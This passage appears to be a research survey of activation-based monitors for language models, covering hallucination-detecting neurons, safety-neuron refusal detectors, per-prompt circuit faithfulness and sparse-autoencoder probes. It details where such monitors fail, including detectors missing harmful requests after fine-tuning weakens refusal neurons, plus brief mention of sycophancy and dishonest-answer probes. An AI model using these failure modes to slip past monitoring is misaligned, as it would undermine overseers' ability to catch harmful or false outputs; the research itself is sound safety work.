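Several recent monitors for language models read only a small set of neurons, selected by how differently they behave in labelled good and bad cases rather than by the damage from ablating them. This work shows how well a few neurons can work as a monitor, but it doesn't test whether neurons with high importance scores work better than others.

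Gao, Chen and colleagues selected neurons in six language models by training a classifier with an L1 penalty on the CETT values of every MLP neuron. The training data were 1,000 trivia questions that a model answered correctly ten times out of ten and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They called the neurons with positive weights, usually fewer than 1 in 1,000, "H-Neurons".

On new trivia answers, half of them false, classifiers using the selected neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine that does not exist, the selected neurons scored 72% to 97% in five models but only 43% in Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than guessing. The tests compared the selected neurons only with random ones, so they do not show whether selecting neurons is better than reading a full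 layer.

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on medical questions. For each model, they trained linear probes on the layer where detection worked best. The table gives the AUROC for detecting false answers.

| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Full layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 |
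| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 |

Selected neurons beat the full layer in every model, but so did 500 neurons picked at random. Careful selection helped mainly with fewer than about 50 neurons, and its advantage over random choice had disappeared by about 300. The full layer contains every neuron in the smaller sets, so it cannot hold less information. It probably scored lower because it is hard to fit more than 10,000 weights to a limited number of examples.

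The combined scores also overstate how well some of these probes judge single answers. The researchers pooled four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron gave false answers to 74% of questions in one dataset and 5% in another, so a probe could do well on the pooled data just by recognising which dataset a question came from. When they trained and tested a Meditron probe on the harder of these two datasets alone, its AUROC was only 0.58. Llama's probe scored higher on the same dataset, at 0.79.

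Llama's results also show how the base rate affects precision. Llama had the best AUROC in the table but the lowest precision, because only 21% of its answers were false. At a threshold that caught 90% of false answers, 41% of the flagged answers were false. Out of 1,000 answers, that means catching about 187 of 208 false ones, with about 265 false alarms.

A comparison on general knowledge had a similar outcome. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) ranked neurons on one set of factual questions, then used the same neurons to train classifiers for other datasets. On held-out trivia questions, small neural networks trained on the selected neurons had AUROCs of 0.843, 0.833 and 0.830 in three models, compared with 0.826, 0.839 and 0.820 for those trained on the final residual stream. The scores remained close when the researchers used the best residual-stream layer instead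 of the last and limited the neurons to that layer and earlier ones.

Thousands of random neurons did slightly better than the same number of selected ones on the dataset used for ranking. Selection was more useful with small sets. On the trivia questions, a linear probe on 16 selected neurons outperformed one on the final residual stream. Derogar Odolou and colleagues conclude that many neurons carry the signal and the selected ones are a compact way to read it.

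### Which neurons, and for which questions

If many neurons carry the same signal, a method's choice among them may be somewhat arbitrary. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu et al., 2026) repeated the H-Neurons approach on Gemma 3 4B with three sets of questions. Nine neurons detected false trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.811, eight reached 0.974 on biomedical questions, and four reached only 0.628 on web search questions.

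Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. Replacing the L1 penalty with L2 and taking the same number of top-ranked neurons gave a set that overlapped the original by at most 25%. An auditor could therefore trust such a monitor's measured error rates without accepting that its neurons are "the hallucination neurons".

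Neurons that are good for detection may have little influence on the answer. Vankadaru and colleagues changed the activations of their selected neurons, and this affected the model's answers little more than changing random neurons did. None of their 16 comparisons with controls was statistically significant, although some had too few false answers to be reliable. Cavus and colleagues did find an effect when they set nine selected neurons to zero, but accuracy fell only from 49.6% to 47.2%, and setting random neurons to zero lowered it to 48.2%. An importance score based on accuracy would rank such neurons low even though they work well in a monitor.

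How well these monitors transfer depends on how different the new questions are. In the tests by Cavus and colleagues, a probe trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions, but one trained on biomedical questions had an AUROC of only 0.626 on trivia. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) covers more varied tasks, including legal questions, moral judgments and finding flaws in code. Across five models, the average AUROC was 0.783 within the training domain and 0.563, not much better than chance, in a different one.

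### Neurons associated with refusal and harm

Other monitors try to predict harmful requests or responses. In *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), a classifier uses the activations of 1,500 "safety neurons" at the end of a prompt to predict whether the model's response will be harmful. After training on one dataset, it averaged 79.4% accuracy on other benchmarks. This directly tests prediction on individual prompts, and the prediction comes early enough to block the response.

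Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, argue that the weights of an ordinary probe are a poor way to identify safety neurons. When there are far more neurons than training prompts, many different sets of weights fit the data, and a large weight may belong to a neuron that is only correlated with harm. Zhao and colleagues instead test each neuron separately on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. They discard neurons that also respond strongly to ordinary exam questions, then rank the rest by how well each separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

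A classifier uses the activations of the top-ranked neurons to detect harmful requests. When it detects one, the system holds those neurons at their average activation for harmful prompts, which triggers a refusal. This reduced the average success rate of attacks to 2% or less, but holding the neurons at that level for every request, without a detector, gave similar results. The figure therefore measures the effect of the whole defence, not the detector's accuracy.

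Further training can change the activations that such a detector uses. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examines neurons that distinguish harmful from harmless requests in five code-writing models. After 600 training updates on harmful examples, many of these neurons were less active, and the models complied with more harmful requests. A detector with its old threshold might then miss requests it used to catch, so its operators would need to remeasure its error rates after any such training.

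## Circuits checked one input at a time

A circuit's faithfulness, like an importance score, is usually an average over many inputs. Two studies checked language model circuits on single prompts and found large differences that did not show in the average.

### The indirect object task

Most of the evidence concerns one circuit. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The subject, "John", appears twice. One can solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, discarding any that appear twice and choosing the one that remains.

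GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 of them. They worked backwards from the output with a method called path patching. They ran the model on a normal prompt, but replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a prompt with three unrelated names. If this greatly reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", they included the head in the circuit. They then looked for the heads that influence those heads, and so on.

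The resulting circuit roughly follows the simple procedure. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others, called S-Inhibition heads, use this signal to steer later heads away from "John". The later heads, called Name Movers, copy the remaining name to the output.

### How an average can hide single prompts

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. They used mean ablation, replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over prompts with three unrelated names. The logit difference averaged 3.56 in the full model, and the circuit's average was within 0.46 of that, so by this measure the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

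This score compares two averages, so differences on single prompts can cancel. Suppose the model's logit differences on four prompts are 4, 4, 4 and −1, and a circuit's are 3.5, 3.5, 3 and 1. Both average 2.75, so the circuit scores 100%. But on the fourth prompt the model chooses the wrong name and the circuit chooses the right one.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) calculated the score separately for each prompt. Even among the middle half of prompts, it varied by up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The average also depended on how the researchers removed the rest of the model, and some reasonable methods gave typical scores well above 100%. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that such scores can rank the worse of two equally large circuits higher. In one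 set of these misranked pairs, the circuit with the better score did about 25 percentage points worse on new prompts.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue that the extreme scores on single prompts are mostly harmless. The score divides the circuit's effect by the model's, so it becomes huge when the model's effect is close to zero. They found that the raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

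This explains the extreme percentages, but a small raw gap between the model and the circuit can still change the answer. If the model rates "Mary" 0.01 above "John" and the circuit rates her 0.5 above him, the score is 5,000%, yet both answer "Mary". If the circuit instead rates "John" 0.1 above "Mary", the raw gap is smaller but the answer is different. Comparing the outputs without dividing by the model's effect is a better test of single decisions, and both studies below do this.

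### The worst of a million pairs

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which a circuit and its model differ most. They tested the indirect object, docstring and greater-than circuits. The docstring circuit comes from a small four-layer model, and its task is to name the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. The greater-than circuit, like the indirect object circuit, comes from GPT-2 small. Its task is to complete sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with two digits above 94.

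They used resample ablation, which replaces activations outside the circuit with those from another prompt. For each task they combined 1,000 ordinary prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts, which gave a million pairs. They then measured the KL divergence between the model's probabilities for the next word, P, and the circuit's, Q:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_w P(w)\,\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

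The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model is certain of a word, a divergence of 0.59 means that the circuit gives that word a probability of about 55%. At a divergence of 5.15 the probability is about 1 in 170, and at 14.64 it is about 1 in 2.3 million.

| Task | Mean, any pairing | Worst, any pairing | Mean, matched pairs | Worst, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
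| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The first two columns come from an unusually harsh test, because any prompt could supply the replacement activations. In the worst pair, Sean gives Tiffany a basketball at a house, while the replacement prompt has different people, a garden and a drink. The model's top answer was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this test because the proposed mechanism doesn't depend on the object or the place, so changing them should not matter. But researchers had originally found and tested the circuit with the same object and place in both prompts.

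The last two columns come from the milder test, which restores the original kind of pairing. The average for the indirect object task falls from 5.15 to 0.59, so the harsh pairings account for most of the average divergence, but not for the worst cases. In one matched pair, where Jacob gives a necklace to Stephen, the model correctly chose "Stephen" but the circuit strongly preferred "Jacob". Half of the matched pairs had a divergence of 0.42 or less, so failures this bad are rare, but the prompts that cause them look ordinary.

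The object in the prompt seems to be part of the reason the circuit does worse on some inputs. The dataset had only eight objects, and in the harsh test, six of the ten worst pairs featured a kiss or a necklace. The other four, including the worst, featured a basketball. A breakdown of all the prompts confirmed that the circuit did especially badly on romantic objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit may become active for such objects, but they did not test this.

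The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst pairs under the harsh test, its top answer was the same as the model's. In these pairs, the replacement prompt allowed many more answers than the original. For example, a prompt with the year 1694 allows only five answers, while a replacement with 1601 allows 98, so activations from the replacement push the circuit towards many numbers that the original rules out.

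In the matched test, the circuit's worst cases were barely failures. For an event that began in 1520, the model's top answer was 30 and the circuit's was 21. Both are valid, although they differ. A circuit that does well on average can therefore also do well on individual inputs, but one has to check the worst cases to know whether it does.

### Right answers and wrong answers

A large divergence doesn't show whether the model was right or wrong on that prompt. In the examples above, the model was right and the circuit failed. A monitor for errors has to deal with the opposite case, which Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested directly. They split the prompts by whether the full model answers correctly and calculated an agreement rate for each group:

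$$A_{\text{ok}} = \Pr(\text{circuit's answer} = \text{model's answer} \mid \text{model right})$$

$$A_{\text{err}} = \Pr(\text{circuit's answer} = \text{model's answer} \mid \text{model wrong})$$

To count towards the second rate, a circuit has to give the same wrong answer as the model. A circuit that gives the right answer when the model is wrong counts as disagreeing.

For the indirect object task, the answer is whichever of the two names has the higher score. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts, or 0.9%. Zhang and colleagues tested the circuit found by hand and circuits from three automated methods. ACDC goes through the connections one at a time and removes each one if doing so barely changes the output, EAP-IG ranks connections using gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. The table gives their results with mean ablation. Faithfulness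 is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for the full model.

| Circuit | Average faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The circuit found by hand agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts, yet it fails to reproduce 85% of the model's errors. This resembles the earlier invented example, in which the same failure occurred despite 98.2% overall agreement. EAP-IG did best at reproducing errors, but its circuit has 6,498 connections, compared with 402 for ACDC and about 260 for Edge Pruning.

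Checking the worst percentiles might not reveal the problem either. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 1,050 independent prompts are enough to put an upper bound on the 99th percentile of the divergence with 95% confidence. But GPT-2 small gets only 0.9% of these prompts wrong, so the bound could hold even if the circuit failed on every prompt the model gets wrong.

### Why circuits miss errors

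All three automated methods are designed to match the full model's output, whether it is right or wrong, so a reward for correct answers does not explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues tested several other possible explanations.

Circuits may reproduce wrong answers less often than right ones partly because errors are rare in the prompts used to find them. But the gap also appeared where errors were common, so rarity cannot be the whole explanation. Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, gave wrong answers to 38% of the difficult science questions used to find its circuits. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the right answers but only 54.4% of the wrong ones.

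Giving errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search on the indirect object task raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. On 100,000 prompts with 884 errors, the circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer correct answers.

Another possibility is that errors are close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that had nearly the same margin, the difference between the model's two highest scores. Several of the gaps between circuits' reproduction rates for correct answers and errors then shrank or disappeared. A circuit for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers on the difficult science questions but 46.7% of those with matched margins. It reproduced 54.9% of the errors, so it did no worse on errors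 than on correct answers with similar margins.

On the indirect object task, small margins explain much less of the gap. The circuit found by hand still reproduced 94.9% of correct answers whose margins matched those of the errors, but only 14.8% of the errors themselves. The circuit must be missing something specific to the errors.

The results also depend on the ablation method. With resample ablation, the same circuit reproduced 40.6% of errors and 91.2% of correct answers, a smaller but still large gap.

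The docstring task provides a real counterexample, in which a circuit's average faithfulness improved but it reproduced fewer of the model's errors. Under mean ablation, an EAP-IG circuit with 500 connections reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. Its average faithfulness was 0.651, the lowest of any docstring circuit in the study. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the missing activations with constants trained to bring the circuit's output closer to the model's. Average faithfulness rose to 1.043 and agreement on correct answers rose to about 90%, but agreement on errors fell to 60.0%.

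### Adding the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues also tried to repair the circuit found by hand. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each a single attention head at one position in the sentence. The search rewarded reproducing the model's errors and penalised adding heads or losing more than half a percentage point of agreement on correct answers. It selected 63 additions to the original 26.

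They tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. Agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.34% to 98.93%. Random additions of a similar kind reached at most 41.3% agreement on errors. Shifting the original circuit's scores towards the subject's name reached only 20.4%, so the improvement did not come from making the circuit wrong more often. On another sample of 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell somewhat more, by 0.85 percentage points.

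The repair also helps explain why the model makes these mistakes. In one prompt, Courtney gives a bone to Sara, but the model chooses "Courtney". The added heads carry information about the object to the S-Inhibition heads, which then steer the Name Movers away from the subject less strongly. Zhang and colleagues took the 137 errors that only the larger circuit reproduced and replaced the information from the object's position with what the heads would have read there if the object had been a snack. This restored the right answer in 107 cases.

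These results support the suspicion that the object affects the model through heads outside the original circuit. They also suggest why the circuit looked so good under mean ablation. The averages come from prompts with many different objects, so they erase most of the information the omitted heads contribute about any particular object. However, this explanation applies only to the errors that the repair corrected, and the repaired circuit is more than three times the size of the original.

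### Explaining errors and detecting them

When GPT-2 small outputs the wrong name, the circuit found by hand usually outputs the right one, so tracing the circuit's steps cannot show what went wrong. A compact explanation can therefore have an excellent average score and still be weakest on the decisions a monitor has to catch.

As in the invented case, however, a monitor could still detect errors by flagging every prompt on which the circuit and the model disagree. On the 26,000 test prompts, the original circuit would catch 193 of the 225 errors with about 170 false alarms, so about 53% of its flags would be right. The repaired circuit would catch only 56 errors with about 276 false alarms, and about 17% of its flags would be right. The repair makes the circuit a better explanation and a worse detector. (These figures follow from the agreement rates; Zhang and colleagues did not test the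 circuits as monitors.)

This method works here because the original circuit is slightly better at the task than the full model. A few lines of code that pick the name mentioned only once could give the same benefit. The method works less well on harder tasks. For the Gemma circuit with 1% of the connections, about 61% of flags would be right, but random flags would be right 40% of the time because the model gets 40% of the test questions wrong. The docstring circuit that reproduced errors best would flag a larger share of correct answers than of errors, which is worse than guessing.

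A monitor may not need a circuit. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) trained a linear probe on GPT-2 small's residual stream to predict failures on 300 indirect object prompts, and the probe reached an AUROC of 0.929. They counted a failure whenever the model's free continuation did not start with the right name. This criterion produced 61 failures in 300 prompts, a much higher rate than in the two-name test.

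The probe's success depended mostly on one phrase. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", so flagging that phrase alone would catch 42 of the 61 failures with 3 false alarms. Moghadasi and Ghaderi warn that the AUROC is therefore a poor guide to how such a probe would perform on other text. Still, the probe detected a connection between the object and failure that the published circuit leaves out.

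### What a circuit is meant to explain

Defenders of circuits can reply that a circuit should explain how the model does a task, and that the model's errors are a separate subject. The procedure Wang and colleagues propose always gives the right name on ordinary prompts, so a circuit that implemented it perfectly would reproduce none of the model's errors. Their definition of faithfulness requires only that the circuit perform the task as well as the full model.

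Understanding how a model does a task can also help people predict its errors. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model rules out names that appear twice, mentioning Mary a second time should cause errors. When they added a sentence about the indirect object between the two parts of the prompt, the share of wrong choices rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra sentence about the subject instead, the share was 0.4%. As with the bracket-counting circuit, researchers used the circuit to find a class of inputs that the model gets wrong. Wang and colleagues concede that, with enough effort, people could have found these examples without it.

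The reply is a good defence of the original paper but is less convincing for the automated methods, which are designed to match the model's whole output, including its errors. The reply also implies that a high score on a task is not evidence that the circuit can explain a bad decision, because a circuit may correctly describe how a model usually succeeds and still omit whatever causes a particular failure.

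One circuit may not explain how a model does a task, even when we consider only its correct answers. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small relies on different connections when the same task is worded differently. They also tested OpenAI's weight-sparse models and found that circuits for different wordings overlapped more as the weights became sparser. But in one of the two tasks, the overlap between unrelated tasks rose by a similar amount, so the increase may only mean that a sparse model reuses the same few parts regardless of the task.

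*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task, using words that were more or less common in the training data. The circuits had different connections, but in every model except the smallest, a shared core was enough for at least 99% of their performance. Different connections therefore don't prove that the computation differs, although this experiment varied the words and not the structure of the prompt.

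Another approach is to find a new circuit for every prompt. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that small circuits found this way can recover much of a model's performance on a single question. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for each of many indirect object prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the indirect object or the subject came first. These groups could help monitor individual inputs if wrong answers tended to have unusual circuits. But Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the model answered correctly, so we can't tell from their results whether this is true.

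## Monitors built on sparse features compared with monitors built on raw activations

Circuits, modules and importance scores all use parts that a network already has, such as neurons and attention heads. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns new coordinates for a layer's activations, with only a few nonzero entries for any input. Researchers can therefore test the effect of sparsity within a single network. They train one probe on the sparse coordinates and another on the raw activations from the same layer, then compare how well each predicts the same labels.

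### How a sparse autoencoder works

An encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer list of latents h, a sparsity rule sets most of them to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the rest. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write the standard version as

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

and the training loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

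The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction x̂. The second is an L1 penalty that keeps the latents sparse. Newer SAEs often use a different rule, such as TopK, which keeps the k largest latents, or JumpReLU, which keeps every latent above a learned threshold. The L0 of an SAE is the average number of active latents per activation vector. Each latent has its own direction in the decoder, and the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the active latents' directions.

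Suppose a layer has two neurons and an SAE has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder takes the inner product of the activation with each direction, and a TopK rule keeps only the largest. The activation (3, 4) produces 3, 4 and 5, so only the third latent stays active, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction. The activation (3, 1) produces 3, 1 and 2.6, so the decoder returns (3, 0). The SAE has lost the second coordinate, so a monitor that reads only the latents cannot distinguish (3, 1) from (3, 0).

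The same SAE can also help a linear probe. The point (3, 4) lies halfway between (6, 0) and (0, 8), so a linear probe on the raw activations always gives it the average of their two scores and cannot rank it above both. A linear probe on the latents can, because the third latent is active on (3, 4) and on neither of the others. So although an SAE cannot add information, a linear probe on its latents may do better or worse than one on the raw activations.

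Real SAEs are much larger. The SAEs Google released for Gemma-2-9B turn an activation vector of 3,584 numbers into between about 16,000 and a million latents, of which perhaps a few hundred are active.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each prompt and recorded the activations at the last token in layer 20, where ordinary probes did best. They then trained each SAE probe in three steps:

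1. Encode the activations from the training prompts with the SAE.
2. Calculate each latent's average on the positive and on the negative examples, and keep the k latents with the largest difference.
3. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to those latents.

A latent that averages 2.0 on basketball players and 0.1 on other athletes would rank above one that averages 5.0 and 4.5. The researchers used 16 latents for probes that people could easily interpret and 128 for better performance.

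They compared these probes with five methods that use raw activations: ordinary logistic regression, logistic regression on the leading principal components, nearest neighbours, a collection of decision trees (XGBoost) and a small neural network. For each task, they simulated an engineer who picks the method with the best AUROC on validation data, then measured that method on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. Picking the method by its test results would have been unfair, since trying many SAE probes makes it likely that one wins by luck.

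Adding SAE probes to the set of candidate monitors can lower the test score of the monitor chosen. If an SAE probe scores 0.93 in validation but 0.90 on the test, and the best alternative scores 0.92 on both, an engineer who chooses by validation score picks the SAE probe and gets a test score 0.02 lower.

With plenty of balanced training data, the engineer would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues were not surprised, because a good starting representation matters less when there are enough labels to learn from. They expected sparse features to be more useful in harder conditions, so they also varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half the training labels.

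SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance under any of these conditions. In some, the engineer would have picked SAE probes for as many as 40 datasets, so the probes had a fair chance to help. Flipped labels make the validation data unreliable too, so for that condition the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better.

The result for scarce labels is the most damaging, because in theory a sparse probe needs far fewer examples when a few coordinates encode the concept. Real latents may not meet that condition, since an SAE discards some information and may spread a concept over many latents. A handful of examples may also be too few to find the right latents among 16,000 or more. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a model's "true" features, if they could be found, might give probes only a mild advantage.

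Examples of bad behaviour are usually scarce, but examples of normal behaviour are plentiful. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained linear, SAE and other probes with between 1 and 10 positive examples. Using many negative examples, rather than the same number as positives, raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam detection and by 0.055 on detecting dishonest answers. Developers can therefore reduce the problem of scarce positive examples without making the features sparser.

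### When the inputs change

Kantamneni and colleagues also trained probes on eight tasks and tested them on altered inputs, such as text in another language or text with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Logistic regression on raw activations often generalised better than SAE probes.

On the task of detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. They tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't reflect this, so a person who trusted it would have missed the phrase in every French prompt.

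Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that failures like these are not evidence against sparse representations in general. They tested SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, where some combinations of concepts appeared only in the test. The SAEs did badly because they had learned the wrong directions. Replacing the encoder with a slower method that searches for the best sparse code for each input did not fix this, but the same method recovered the concepts almost perfectly when given the correct directions.

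On real activations from Pythia-70M, the slower method slightly outperformed probes on the raw activations when it used directions learned by a different procedure. No SAE outperformed these probes. Better ways of learning the directions might therefore make sparse monitors competitive, but nobody has yet found one that works at the scale of large models.

### Less sparse SAEs made better probes

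Before the main comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues tested many SAEs that differed in width and L0. Width made little difference, but probes did better when the SAE had a higher L0, and also when they used more latents. They therefore used the least sparse SAE available at each of three widths, and the resulting probes still did not beat the baselines.

Probes got worse as L0 fell, whereas they should have improved if sparser representations were easier to monitor. They probably got worse because a sparser SAE discards more of the activation, including information that some probes need. Tyagi and Heimersheim likewise got worse results from an SAE with an L0 of 259 than from one with an L0 of 408, but the first SAE was also 16 times wider, so sparsity may not be the only reason.

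L0 here is a property of the SAE, not of the language model, which was the same throughout. The result is therefore not direct evidence about whether a network trained with sparse weights or activations would be easier to monitor.

### Where SAE probes win

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues reported better results for SAE probes in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025). They used all of an SAE's latents instead of a selected few, added up each latent over all the tokens in a text, and recorded only whether the total was above zero. On safety-related classification tasks, they report macro-F1 scores above 0.8, higher than those of probes on raw activations or word counts.

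Their raw-activation probes, however, read only the last token. If a long message contains a threat near the beginning, a latent for threats may be active there and inactive by the end, so a probe that combines all tokens has an advantage unrelated to sparsity.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this explanation on a sample of their datasets. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. Taking each latent's highest value on any token, known as max-pooling, raised this to 19.6%. The researchers then gave the raw-activation probes a way to combine tokens too:

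$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t \,(x_t^\top v), \qquad a = \mathrm{softmax}(x_1^\top q, \dots, x_n^\top q)$$

Here the learned vector q identifies which tokens matter, and the learned vector v identifies the relevant information in them. When the baselines included these probes, and both the SAE probes and the baselines could use either one token or all of them, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

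More than half of the apparent advantage therefore came from a weak baseline. This may not fully explain the results of Gallifant and colleagues. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes that the two papers also differ in their models, data, classifiers and choice of latents. Kantamneni and colleagues tested one of those differences by recording only whether each latent was active, which did not help significantly.

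### OpenAI's comparison

The best evidence for SAE monitors comes from Tillman and Mossing's *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025). Working at OpenAI, they used activations from a version of ChatGPT-4o and an SAE with about 512,000 latents, 64 of them active per token. They trained probes to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. The test sets ranged from 522 passages for harassment, 149 of them positive examples, to 2,030 factual answers.

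Probes on about 1,000 max-pooled latents generally outperformed linear probes on the last token's raw activations. For harassment, ten latents gave competitive results when training data was plentiful. On film reviews, however, max-pooled latents did worse than the last token alone when there were few labels, probably because the last token already summarises the sentiment and the other tokens add noise.

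Tillman and Mossing found that max-pooling the raw activations did not help. They also max-pooled the SAE encoder's output before the sparsity rule had set anything to zero, and those probes performed about as well as the probes on sparse features. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the directions the SAE had learned and the pooling over tokens, not from sparsity.

Without pooling, such a probe has no mathematical advantage, because the encoder's output before the sparsity rule, like a router's scores, is a linear function of the activations plus a constant. Training for sparsity may still have helped the SAE find good directions. The study did not include a raw-activation probe that learns which tokens to attend to. In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, most of the SAE's advantage disappeared when it was compared with that baseline.

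SAE probes were also sometimes less reliable on new kinds of input. Tillman and Mossing trained probes only on English text, or only on multi-turn conversations, and tested them on the rest of the data. When SAE probes and raw-activation probes were equally accurate on familiar inputs, the SAE probes did worse on unfamiliar ones in two of four cases.

A method without an SAE was the most efficient with few labels. It adds a question to the end of the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and trains a linear probe on the activations that follow. This requires more computation each time the monitor runs, so Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes when the extra computation is too much and training data is plentiful. They also mention that a much smaller model, trained specifically for moderation, matched or slightly beat their best methods at detecting harassment and violence.

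### What readable latents are good for

A less accurate probe may be worth having if people can understand it. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) compared probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Gemma-2 models. The SAE probe was less accurate than the raw-activation probe but easier to interpret, because it relied on a few large weights while the raw-activation probe spread its weight over thousands of entries.

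Readable latents can also reveal problems in the training data. One of the datasets used by Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a probe could distinguish human writing from ChatGPT text. A latent that responds mainly to punctuation achieved an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A monitor trained on these data might seem to work and then fail in use. But the researchers could also find the flaw with an ordinary probe, which responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

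An SAE had an advantage on a dataset about grammar. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to check 1,000 of its labels, and the majority disagreed with about a quarter of them. One SAE latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and it classified the wrongly labelled sentences correctly much more often than the ordinary probe did. The SAE had learned this latent without labels, so the wrong labels could not affect it. Across all the sentences, though, the latent and the ordinary probe were about equally accurate.

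A sparse dictionary may have no single latent for the property a monitor is meant to detect. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) examined a model that analyses particle-physics data. A linear probe predicted errors in the reconstructed angle with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the study's tests for predicting these errors. The dictionary did contain readable latents for other properties, such as how clean a signal was.

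### Do SAE quality scores predict useful probes?

Developers usually judge an SAE by how accurately it reconstructs activations at a given L0. To calculate one measure of accuracy, loss recovered, they replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and check how much worse the language model predicts text. Suppose the model's loss is normally 2, rises to 10 if the activations are set to zero, and is 2.4 with the reconstruction. The SAE then recovers (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2) = 95% of the loss.

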